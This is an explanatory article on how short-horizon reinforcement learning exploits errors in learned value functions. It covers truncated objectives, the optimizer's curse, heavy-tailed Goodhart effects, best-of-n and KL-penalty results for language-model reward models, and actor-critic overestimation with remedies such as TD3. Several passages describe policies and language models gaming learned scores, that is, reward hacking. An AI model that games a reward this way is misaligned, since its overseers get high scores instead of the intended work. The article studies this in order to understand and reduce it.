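# How policies exploit errors in learned value functions when optimising over a short horizon

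## What is a learned critic, and why does short-horizon optimisation need one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a game, or a language model that writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, and tracking all the consequences of every action can take too much time or too many resources. Many systems therefore count rewards for only a few steps and use a learned estimate, called the critic or value function, for all later rewards.

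A critic is an approximation, and in some states its estimate is too high. An agent that maximises a few real rewards plus the critic's estimate can raise that total by heading for those states, whether or not any reward follows.

### States, rewards and values

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to another state. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates these terms with a column of five squares. The agent occupies one of the three middle squares, here numbered 1 to 3 from the top, and can move up or down. The episode ends when the agent reaches the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

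The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight down from square 1 earns its reward on the third move, so its return is 0.9² = 0.81. With γ = 0, only the move into the goal has any value, so an agent on square 2 has no reason to prefer down to up. With γ = 1, the agent on square 2 is again indifferent, because it can go up, turn round later and still earn the full reward.

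Two functions record what the agent can expect. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. For γ = 0.9 and the best policy, which always heads down, the values are these:

| Square | Q for up | Q for down | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
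| 3 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Bellman equation ties each entry to its neighbours:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (expected value of Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Moving up from square 2 gives no reward and leads to square 1, which has a value of 0.81, so the value of the move is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. This value accounts for all future rewards, but it can be calculated from one step of reward and the value of the next state.

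### How a critic learns

A table can hold values for five squares, but not for every possible screen of a video game or draft of an essay, so engineers train a neural network to approximate V or Q. One way to train it is Monte Carlo estimation, which runs the policy to the end of the episode, adds up the rewards, and moves the estimate towards the observed return. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead updates the estimate for s after a single step, moving it towards the target r + γV(s′). The difference between the target and the estimate is the TD error. The target includes the critic's own estimate of a later state, and using one estimate to train another in this way is called bootstrapping.

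Murphy traces a run of Q-learning, a TD method, on the column of squares. All estimates start at zero, and each update fully replaces the old estimate with the target. In the first episode, the agent wanders until it reaches the goal, which sets the value of going down from square 3 to 1. In the second episode, the value of going down from square 2 becomes 0.9, and in the third, the value of going down from square 1 becomes 0.81. The information travels back one square per episode. An error in the estimate at square 3 would spread to squares 2 and 1 in the same way.

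A small TD error does not guarantee an accurate critic, because the TD error only compares the critic with itself one step later. Critic error here means the critic's estimate minus the true expected return under the reward used in training. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in a simulated combination lock. The lock has a row of states, each with one correct action out of two, and a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They trained one critic with targets that looked one step ahead and another with targets that looked 64 steps ahead, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The TD errors were similar, but the one-step critic was much further from the true values, and its error grew with distance from the goal.

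Measuring critic error directly takes more work because it requires finding the true return. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) measured this error for simulated walking robots by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaging the discounted returns and comparing the result with the critic's average estimate.

Their robots used an actor-critic method, in which one network, the actor, holds the policy and another, the critic, estimates Q. In the version they studied, training calculates how Q would change if the action changed slightly, then shifts the actor in the direction that raises Q. Rewards train the critic and influence the actor only through it, so if Q slopes the wrong way, the update moves the actor in the wrong direction.

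The source of the data also affects whether a critic's errors get corrected. On-policy methods learn from actions that the current policy has just taken. Off-policy methods can also learn from other behaviour, such as a replay buffer of the agent's past experience or recordings of people. Offline reinforcement learning is the extreme case, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset with no new interaction. An agent that can still act may visit an overrated state, collect less reward than the critic estimated, and so generate data that corrects the estimate. An offline agent cannot collect this data during training.

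### The truncated objective

A system that optimises over a short horizon maximises the expected value of this sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

The first H terms are real or simulated rewards. The last term is the terminal value, which is the critic's estimate for the state reached after H steps, discounted to the present. When the policy is fixed, the sum is a training target for the critic, as in the 64-step targets above. In planning, the agent searches for the sequence of H actions with the highest sum, carries out the first action and then plans again. In policy training, the sum is the score for rollouts (runs of the policy) that end before the task is finished.

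Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* that if V were exact for the optimal policy, the H-step problem would have the same solution as the infinite-horizon one for any H of at least 1, because it is the Bellman equation unrolled H times. This requires the same γ throughout and no further constraints on what happens beyond the horizon.

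Their truck experiment shows what happens without a terminal value. The controller chooses speed and lane on a simulated three-lane highway, and they tested each version on 100 episodes with noisy sensor readings. Planning one step ahead with a terminal value of zero, the truck crashed in 86% of episodes because it held its speed behind slower vehicles until the penalty for braking looked too high. With a learned critic supplying the terminal value, the same one-step planner never crashed. Adding a second planning step also eliminated the crashes without a critic, but the critic improved driving as well. Planning three steps with the critic gave a penalty of 329 per step on the controller's own scale, against 754 for five steps without it.

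A poor terminal value can itself cause harm. The same team tried one computed by simulating a simple driving rule for 10 further steps. It consistently overestimated the gaps the truck would keep, and the one-step planner crashed in 39% of episodes. Extending the simulation to 20 steps raised the crash rate to 43%.

How much of the total rests on the last term depends on γ and H. Take γ = 0.99, H = 5 and a reward of 1 at every step, forever. The full return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The five rewards that the objective counts come to

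1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.90

and the critic has to supply the other 95.10, which is 0.99⁵ × 100. Now suppose that the critic's estimate at the last state is 110 instead of 100, an error of 10%. After discounting, the error adds 9.51 to the score, nearly twice all the real reward counted.

The critic's error at the last state can be enough to reverse a choice. Suppose one plan earns 1 at each of the five steps and ends in a state that the critic correctly values at 100. With discounting, its score is 100. A second plan earns nothing for five steps and ends in a state also worth 100, but the critic values that state at 110. Discounted by 0.951 over the five steps, this gives a score of about 104.6, so the optimiser picks the second plan, although its true value is only 95.1. An error of 5.2 at the last state would have been enough.

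### Why practice truncates

A system can avoid the problem by counting real rewards until the remainder no longer matters. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) gives a bound for this approach. If returns lie between 0 and some maximum, stopping after H steps with no terminal value loses at most γ^H times that maximum, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum of 100, keeping the loss below 1 takes about 460 steps. Few systems can optimise over that many steps.

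When the rewards come from a learned simulation of the environment, the simulation's errors compound. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) bounds the gap between simulated and real returns for full-length rollouts, and the bound contains a factor that grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens that horizon from 10 steps to 100 and makes the factor a hundred times larger. The paper's method instead starts short simulated rollouts from states that earlier policies reached. Shorter rollouts reduce the effect of simulation error but depend more on the critic, so critic error matters more. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves that, compared with acting greedily on the critic, planning over H steps shrinks the influence of critic error by a factor of at least γ^(H−1) but adds a term for simulation error.

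Long returns are noisy even when every reward is real. If each reward varies independently by the same amount and γ = 0.99, the full discounted return has about ten times the variance of the first five steps, so estimating it equally precisely takes about ten times as many runs. A critic replaces the later rewards with a single estimate, which removes most of that noise but introduces any bias in the estimate.

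Longer horizons also take more computing time. The truck's planner with a critic needed 29 milliseconds per decision when looking one step ahead and 176 when looking five steps ahead, against a limit of 200. Computing time is also a constraint, on a larger scale, when training a language model to reason. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating the model's answers takes from roughly 70% to over 90% of the time for each training step when the update waits for all of them. Processors that finish early sit idle until the slowest answers are complete.

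*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, avoids waiting for those slow answers to finish by updating the policy after at most 8,000 new tokens, although an answer may run to 24,000. This cuts training time by 60% compared with the previous best method on a set of competition mathematics problems. The only reward is a 1 for a correct final answer, so an unfinished answer has no reward yet, and the policy update relies on the critic's estimates of how it will turn out. The critic is trained only on finished answers, so its own training doesn't use bootstrapping.

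Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common alternative that trains language models without a critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group average. This requires a reward for every answer, which is harder to arrange when a task takes an agent hours of work with outside tools. If the outcome is months away, it may still be unknown when the rollout ends, and the reward may have to be based on an overseer's approval instead.

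### Critic error and reward misspecification

A policy that scores well but behaves badly may be exploiting errors in its critic, or it may be correctly maximising a misspecified reward, meaning one that differs from what the designers want. Reward misspecification remains even if the critic is exact.

The column of squares can show the first fault. Suppose γ is still 0.9 and the agent plans one step ahead. The reward function is correct, and so are all the critic's estimates except the one for square 1, which is 1.11 instead of 0.81. From square 2, moving up scores 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1.00, and moving down scores 0.90, so the agent moves up. From square 1, moving up again would end the episode with no reward, so the agent moves back down. It repeats these two moves forever and never collects the reward two squares below square 2.

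Murphy describes a loop caused by the reward function instead of by critic error. A football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Even a perfect critic would predict a high return from this behaviour, because the agent does receive the bonus for each touch.

We can tell the two cases apart by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns the policy then collects. The agent on the squares collects zero where the critic estimated about 1. The footballer collects what the critic predicted, so only a measure of success outside the training reward, such as matches won, would reveal the fault.

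Designers can reduce critic error by gathering data in the overrated states, counting more real rewards before relying on the critic, or lowering the estimates where data is scarce. None of these changes what the footballer is rewarded for, and more data would only make its critic better at predicting touches, so designers have to change the reward itself. One way is to give every state a score Φ and add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. The bonuses along any path then cancel except for the terms at its two ends, so going round in circles earns nothing extra and the best policy stays the same as without the bonus.

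Whether a network's mistakes count as reward errors or critic errors depends on the network's role, not on how it was produced. If a learned judge supplies the reward, its mistakes are reward errors, and a critic that predicts the judge's scores perfectly has no critic error.

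## Why does choosing the highest estimate also choose the largest errors?

An action can have the highest estimate because its true value is high or because the critic's error is large and positive. A policy that chooses the highest estimate favours both kinds of action, so the critic can overestimate the chosen actions even if its errors average zero over all actions.

### The maximum of unbiased estimates

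Suppose two actions have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. Each estimate is unbiased, because its error averages zero. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate is one point too high in those cases and one point too low in the other. On average, it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points too high.

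Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the decision maker should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option with the highest true value. Then:

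estimate(i) − true(i) ≥ estimate(i) − true(j) ≥ estimate(j) − true(j)

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than j, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than i. Noise does not affect which option is j, so the last expression averages zero. The chosen option's error must therefore average zero or more.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the bias for Q-learning, whose training target contains the highest estimate among the next state's actions. Suppose that m actions have the same true value and that their errors are independent and uniform between −e and e. The largest error is below x only if all m errors are. Each one is below x with probability y = (x + e)/(2e), so all of them are with probability y^m, which gives y a density of m y^(m−1). Since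 x = e(2y − 1), the expected maximum error is

∫₀¹ e(2y − 1) m y^(m−1) dy = e(2m/(m + 1) − 1) = e(m − 1)/(m + 1)

If n actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent errors distributed uniformly between −e and e, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by e(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. This overestimate is a third of e for two actions, two thirds of e for five and about 0.82e for ten. In the Q-learning target, it is multiplied by the discount factor γ.

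The bias is largest when all actions have equal true values. It shrinks as the best action's true value rises above the others, and disappears once the error ranges of the best and second-best actions no longer overlap. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many small movements lead to roughly equally good places, and small in games, where few moves are good.

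*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound on the largest error without assuming that errors are independent. If the errors of m equally good actions sum to zero and their mean square is C, the largest error is at least √(C/(m − 1)). With five actions and C = 1, the highest estimate is at least 0.5 too high, and it is exactly 0.5 too high when four errors are 0.5 and the fifth is −2.

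### Gaussian errors and the optimizer's curse

Uniform errors never exceed e, however many actions there are. Gaussian errors have no such ceiling, so the bias keeps growing with the number of options, though ever more slowly. For options of equal true value with independent errors, the expected error of the highest estimate is as follows:

| Options | Expected error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
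| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler also looked at three options whose true values lie a distance Δ apart, with errors of standard deviation 1. Their original figures were too low, and their 2007 correction shows the bias shrinking more slowly as Δ grows. The bias is 0.85 at Δ = 0. At Δ = 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, but the bias is still 0.54. At Δ = 3, those figures are 98% and 0.07.

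The estimate for the chosen option is too optimistic, but that option may still be the best one available, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, choosing the highest is sensible.

Noise is more damaging when it is unequal across actions. Suppose one action has a true value of 1, which the critic estimates exactly, and every other action has a true value of 0, which the critic estimates with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. If there are two of these inferior actions, the agent picks one of them 29% of the time. With ten, it picks one 82% of the time, and with 100, almost always. A critic can have errors like these if its training data covers some actions well and others barely at all, and searching over more of the poorly covered actions then makes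 the result worse.

### How much of a high score is error?

Now let the true values differ. Suppose that they follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance a, and that the errors are independent of them and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance b. The score M is the sum of the true value G and the error. For Gaussian variables like these, the expected true value of an option is its score multiplied by

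Cov(G, M)/Var(M) = a/(a + b)

On average, then, a share a/(a + b) of any score is true value, and the remaining b/(a + b) is error.

When true values and errors have equal variance, half of the highest score is expected to be error. For 100 options with a = b = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest is expected to be 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. The option with that score has an expected true value of about 1.77, which is much better than a random choice would give but less than the 2.51 expected with exact estimates. If the error variance is instead nine times the value variance, the highest score rises to about 7.9 and the expected true value falls to 0.79.

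Multiplying each score by a/(a + b) removes the expected disappointment. This is the simplest case of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler propose. If a and b are the same for every option, the correction lowers the estimates without changing their order. If b differs between options, the order can change. For example, when a = 1, a score of 2 with an error variance b of 0.1 becomes 1.82, and a score of 3 with an error variance of 3 becomes 0.75. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. A critic does not provide a reliable measure of its own error. Pessimistic methods, which lower an estimate where data is scarce, have the same problem.

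True value and error can be correlated. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extend the calculation to include a covariance c between them, which changes the multiplier to (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They study the case where true value varies more than error, which makes the multiplier always positive. When error varies more, the multiplier can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so choosing higher scores lowers the expected true value.

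### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

How far we can trust the highest estimate also depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. For example, Gaussian errors are light-tailed, while errors that exceed x with probability 1/x² are heavy-tailed.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined what happens as a selector keeps raising the score an option needs to be accepted. They assumed that error and true value are independent. If the errors have tails as light as a Gaussian's and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted options grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the accepted options returns to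 the average for all options. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth 0. To be estimated above 3, the better option needs an error above 2 and the worse one needs an error above 3. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the better option is about 17 times as likely to pass this threshold, and about 290 times as likely to pass a threshold of 6. If errors instead exceed x with probability 1/x², the better option is 2.25 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 3, 1.44 times at 6 and only 1.11 times at 20. With these errors, a low threshold still favours the better option, but at very high thresholds almost every accepted option passes because of an extreme error.

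Whether optimisation helps depends more on how heavy the error's tail is relative to that of true value than on the error's tail alone. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results showing that, for several families of distributions, optimisation stays useful as long as true value has the heavier tail. If error and true value are dependent, optimisation can reduce true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where true value is low, and the expected true value then falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises.

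The number of draws limits this effect. Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so it can find an error only if one of those candidates has it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and on n. If one candidate in a million has an extreme error, 1,000 draws include one about 0.1% of the time, and a million about 63% of the time. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the highest expected reward grows only as a power of log n.

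Drawing more samples can still lower the true reward. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions, the expected true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, sampling beyond the peak raises the score but lowers the true reward.

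Training a policy can exploit errors that would rarely appear in a limited number of draws. A common safeguard is to penalise KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's distribution of outputs departs from the original policy's. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. Suppose that scores exceed x with probability 1/x³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds more than 1 to the average score but produces a divergence of only about 0.013. At higher thresholds, the same gain requires even less divergence.

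The same paper also tested whether learned reward models have heavy tails. It examined two open models' scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one of the models' scores for 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked roughly Gaussian, and one was ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring sequences found none extreme enough to produce the catastrophic result. This suggests that errors in those two models are light-tailed, but it doesn't show the same for critics, which estimate a different quantity from different data.

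Light tails are no guarantee either, because errors may depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Options worth between −1 and 1 have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The estimates are unbiased at every level of true value. Yet only about one option in 3.5 million is worth more than 5, while errors above 5 occur in 0.6% of the mediocre options. Nearly all the highest scores therefore belong to options worth at most 1. (The paper gives the limit of their true value as 0, but it works out at 1, because the highest scores favour the top of the mediocre range.)

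### Random and systematic error

Averaging k estimates with independent errors divides the standard deviation of the error by √k, so averaging 25 estimates of each option cuts the bias for ten equal options from 1.54 to 0.31. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) introduced another remedy to reinforcement learning, which is to choose an action with one set of estimates and evaluate it with a second set. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the choice no longer inflates the evaluation.

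Neither remedy removes an error that all the estimates share. Suppose each critic's error varies from action to action and has two parts, an independent one with a standard deviation of 1 and one common to all critics with a standard deviation of 0.5. For ten equally good actions, a single critic's highest estimate is 1.72 too high on average. Averaging 25 critics lowers this to 0.83, and adding more cannot lower it below 0.77.

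Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that systematic error can arise without noise. They gave ten actions the same true value in every state and fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a few sampled states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through all its samples but erred more between them, and the overestimation grew. Averaging repeated fits to the same samples would not reduce the error, because each fit would give the same curve.

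Neural networks trained on the same data can share mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites experiments in which ensembles (groups of models whose scores are combined) reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

### Gradient ascent as a search for errors

An actor trained by gradient ascent follows the slope of the critic's estimate rather than comparing a list of actions. This slope is the slope of the true value plus the slope of the error. The true slope is close to zero near the best action, so even a gentle slope in the error can determine which way the actor moves. Suppose the true value of an action x is −x², which is highest at x = 0, and the critic's error is 4x. The critic's estimate, 4x − x², peaks at x = 2, where the estimate is 4 but the true value is −4.

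An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong output. One standard method, described in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), calculates how the network's training loss changes with the input and takes a small step in the direction that raises it. Actor training similarly calculates how the critic's estimate changes with the action. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the gradient of a critic to attack an agent through its observations, and notes that the method is related to ordinary actor training, which adjusts the policy instead of the observations.

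Following a gradient is far more efficient than trying random changes. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) reports that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than randomly perturbed inputs, even when the random noise is much larger. Geometry explains part of the gap. If an action has 100 components, a random step typically has only a tenth of its length along the direction in which the error rises fastest. Even the best of 1,000 random steps raises the error only about a third as much as a gradient step of the same length.

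In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) treat the two searches as the same problem. They train a network to predict the quality of a design, such as a protein sequence or a robot's body, from a fixed set of past experiments. Plain gradient ascent on the prediction tends to move outside the region the data covers and produce poor or even invalid designs with high predicted scores. Their method runs 50 steps of gradient ascent from known designs, treats the results as adversarial examples and trains the network to lower its predictions for them.

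Unlike an attacker, which aims for an error and usually keeps the change small, an actor aims for a high estimate and may move a long way over many updates. Some of its gains in estimated value may be real. Even so, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the upward bias also occurs with actors. They compared the policies produced by two equally small updates, the first along the slope of the critic's estimate and the second along the slope of the true value. The critic's estimate is at least as high for the first policy as for the second, but the first policy's true value is no higher than the second's. So if the critic does not underestimate the second policy on average, its estimate for the first must on average be either correct or too high. Repeated updates can enlarge this bias.

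### When selection is harmless

Selection does no harm if the error is the same for every option. Adding 10 to every action's estimate leaves their order unchanged, and an error that depends only on the state gives an actor no false slope to follow. In the example of two actions with errors of one point, perfectly correlated errors make both estimates too high half the time and both too low the other half, so the higher estimate is unbiased. Such errors can arise when all the options rely on a shared estimate, as in Smith and Winkler's example of rival plans for an oil field that all use one estimate of how much oil it holds.

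Errors that vary between actions do not change the choice if they are too small to close the gaps between true values. However, *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a critic trained only on near-optimal behaviour, where actions have almost equal value, extends that value to actions absent from its training data. Its estimates are then nearly the same for all actions, so small errors can decide which one looks best.

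For the critic's error to leave a planner's choice unchanged, it has to be equal across the states where the plans end, and even that is not always enough. If one plan finishes the task within the horizon, its score contains no terminal value and so no critic error. In the earlier column of squares, with γ = 0.9, suppose that the agent plans one step ahead and the critic overestimates all three middle squares by 0.3. From square 3, moving down ends the episode and scores 1. Moving up leads to square 2, which the critic values at 1.20, so it scores 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. The agent moves up, returns to square 3 on its next move and never enters the goal.

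## How do small errors grow in actor-critic learning, and what limits them?

In actor-critic learning, the actor moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic's next training targets include its own estimates of those actions. A small error can therefore grow over many updates.

### One actor update

The proof by Fujimoto and colleagues that actors also produce an upward bias compares policy A, reached by a small step along the slope of the critic's estimate, with policy T, reached by an equal step along the slope of the true value. If Q̂ is the critic's estimate and Q the true value, both averaged over states, the argument has three steps:

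Q̂(A) ≥ Q̂(T) ≥ Q(T) ≥ Q(A)

The first inequality holds because, for a short enough step, no direction raises the estimate faster than the direction of its gradient. The last holds for the same reason, applied to the true value. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not underestimate policy T on average.

The proof also assumes a deterministic policy and scales both updates to the same length. Without that scaling, it needs the stronger condition that the critic is correct on average for the starting policy and for policies a little way along the true slope. The result allows for zero overestimation and gives no estimate of its size.

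Suppose an action has two components. Raising the first by 1 adds 1 to the true value, and changing the second has no effect. The critic's estimate is correct for the current action and for changes to the first component, but it also rises by 1 for each unit added to the second. A step of length 0.1 along the true slope changes only the first component and raises both the estimate and the true value by 0.1. A step of the same length along the critic's slope raises each component by 0.071. The estimate rises by 0.141 and the true value by 0.071, so the critic now overestimates the policy's value by 0.071. Ten such steps without correcting the critic would widen the gap to 0.71.

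### How bootstrapping adds errors up

A trained critic rarely matches its targets exactly. Let δ be the TD error that remains, meaning the target minus the estimate. Then:

Q̂(s₀, a₀) = r₀ − δ₀ + γ E[Q̂(s₁, a₁)]

The same equation holds for the estimate at the next step, so we can substitute it in:

Q̂(s₀, a₀) = r₀ − δ₀ + γ E[r₁ − δ₁] + γ² E[Q̂(s₂, a₂)]

Continuing to the end of the episode gives:

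Q̂(s₀, a₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] − E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

The first bracket is the true expected return, so the critic learns that return minus the discounted sum of future TD errors. If its estimate is 0.1 above the target at every step, each δ is −0.1, and with γ = 0.99 the critic overestimates the return by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan, 2024) derives the same relation as a Bellman equation for errors, with TD errors in place of rewards.

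Errors also accumulate when the critic fits its targets perfectly on average but the targets are biased. Take the earlier bias of 0.82 for ten equally good actions with errors of up to 1 in either direction. Suppose the critic's estimates are already too high by b on average. The highest of the ten is then too high by b + 0.82, and after discounting, the Q-learning target is too high by γ(b + 0.82). A critic trained on that target acquires the same error. The growth stops when

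b = γ(b + 0.82), which gives b = 0.82γ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is about 81. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no true return can exceed 100, so the error is about four-fifths of the range of possible returns. Starting from zero, the error reaches about 8 after ten rounds of updates and 51 after 100. With γ = 0.9, it never exceeds 7.4. This calculation is close to a worst case because it assumes that all actions are equally good in every state and that new independent errors arise in every round.

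### The loop between actor and critic

Actor-critic methods have no explicit maximum in the target, but the actor has a similar effect. If the critic overrates an action, the actor shifts towards it. The targets for earlier states use the actor's next action, so they include the overestimate. This raises the critic's values for those states, and the actor begins to favour actions that lead to them. The critic's errors therefore make the policy worse, which in turn makes the critic's targets worse.

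Fujimoto and colleagues tested the two halves of this loop separately on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Some critics took their targets from a target network, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. Others took them directly from the current critic. When the policy was fixed, both kinds of critic converged to similar estimates, though the estimates were more volatile without the target network. When the policy kept learning from the critic, the estimates diverged widely unless the target network changed slowly. In this test, bootstrapping therefore caused divergence only when the actor was also learning from the critic.

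New interaction with the environment can stop this loop by correcting the critic's errors. Suppose the critic values an action at 10, but its true return is 4 and the episode ends right after it. Each attempt adds a return of 4 to the data. If each update removes a tenth of the error, the error falls from 6 to 2.1 after ten updates and to 0.7 after twenty. In a fixed dataset that does not contain the action, no record lowers the estimate, yet the critic can still use the 10 in its targets for earlier states.

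*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, accordingly describes online overestimation as benign for exploration, because the agent tries the actions it overrates. It adds that overestimation can still make the critic's parameters explode and leave the network less able to learn. Correction is also incomplete, because each update reduces the error on a small batch of records without guaranteeing a reduction in other states, where the actor may find another overrated action.

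### Measurements on simulated robots

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an actor-critic method for continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints. It has a single critic and a target network. Fujimoto and colleagues trained it for a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the average with returns from 1,000 episodes started from states in the replay buffer.

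DDPG's value estimates were clearly higher than the returns on both robots, even though it already used a target network. The comparison is between averages, so it would not reveal errors that cancel out across states, and a critic whose average estimate matched the average return could still overrate particular actions.

### A second critic

The actor-critic version of double Q-learning has two actors and two critics. Actor 1 picks an action for the next state, critic 2 evaluates it, and the reward plus γ times that evaluation becomes the target for critic 1. Actor 2 and critic 1 supply the target for critic 2 in the same way. The method relies on the two critics' errors being independent.

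Double DQN uses the target network for the evaluation, so it does not need a second critic. In the same tests on Hopper and Walker2d, an actor-critic variant of Double DQN overestimated about as much as DDPG. The actor changes slowly, so the critic and its delayed copy were too similar to give independent estimates. Two separate critics reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. They learned from the same replay buffer, and each trained on the other's estimates, so their errors were not independent either.

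Clipped double Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, uses the lower of the two estimates:

target = r + γ min(Q̂₁(s′, a′), Q̂₂(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the action the actor picks in the next state. One actor, trained on critic 1, is enough, and both critics share the target. Critic 2 lowers the target when its estimate is below critic 1's and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the target is never higher than critic 1 alone would make it. Using the lower estimate greatly reduced the overestimation on both robots.

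The team also proved that a version using tables instead of neural networks converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and other conditions hold, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

How much the minimum subtracts depends on how far the critics disagree. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, treat the two errors as Gaussian variables. If both have mean m and standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ, the lower estimate has an average error of

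m − σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

Take m = 0.5 and σ = 1. If the errors are independent, the average error is −0.06, a slight underestimate. If their correlation is 0.75, it is 0.22, still an overestimate. When the same bias enters every target and γ = 0.99, the accumulated error is about −6 with independent errors and 22 with correlated ones, compared with 50 for a single critic. The rule can therefore correct too much or too little, and the correlation is unknown during training.

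### Slower and smoother updates

Fujimoto and colleagues combined the minimum with three further measures and called the result TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). TD3's target networks move only 0.5% of the way towards the current networks at each of their updates, so they take about 138 updates to close half of a gap. This slow movement lets the critics fit a nearly constant target.

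TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, so the critics can reduce their error before the actor relies on them again. A longer delay would reduce the error further, but the actor would receive too few updates to learn well.

The third measure adds a little random noise to the action used in the target. The critic then learns an average value over nearby actions, so a narrow peak of error at one action has less effect.

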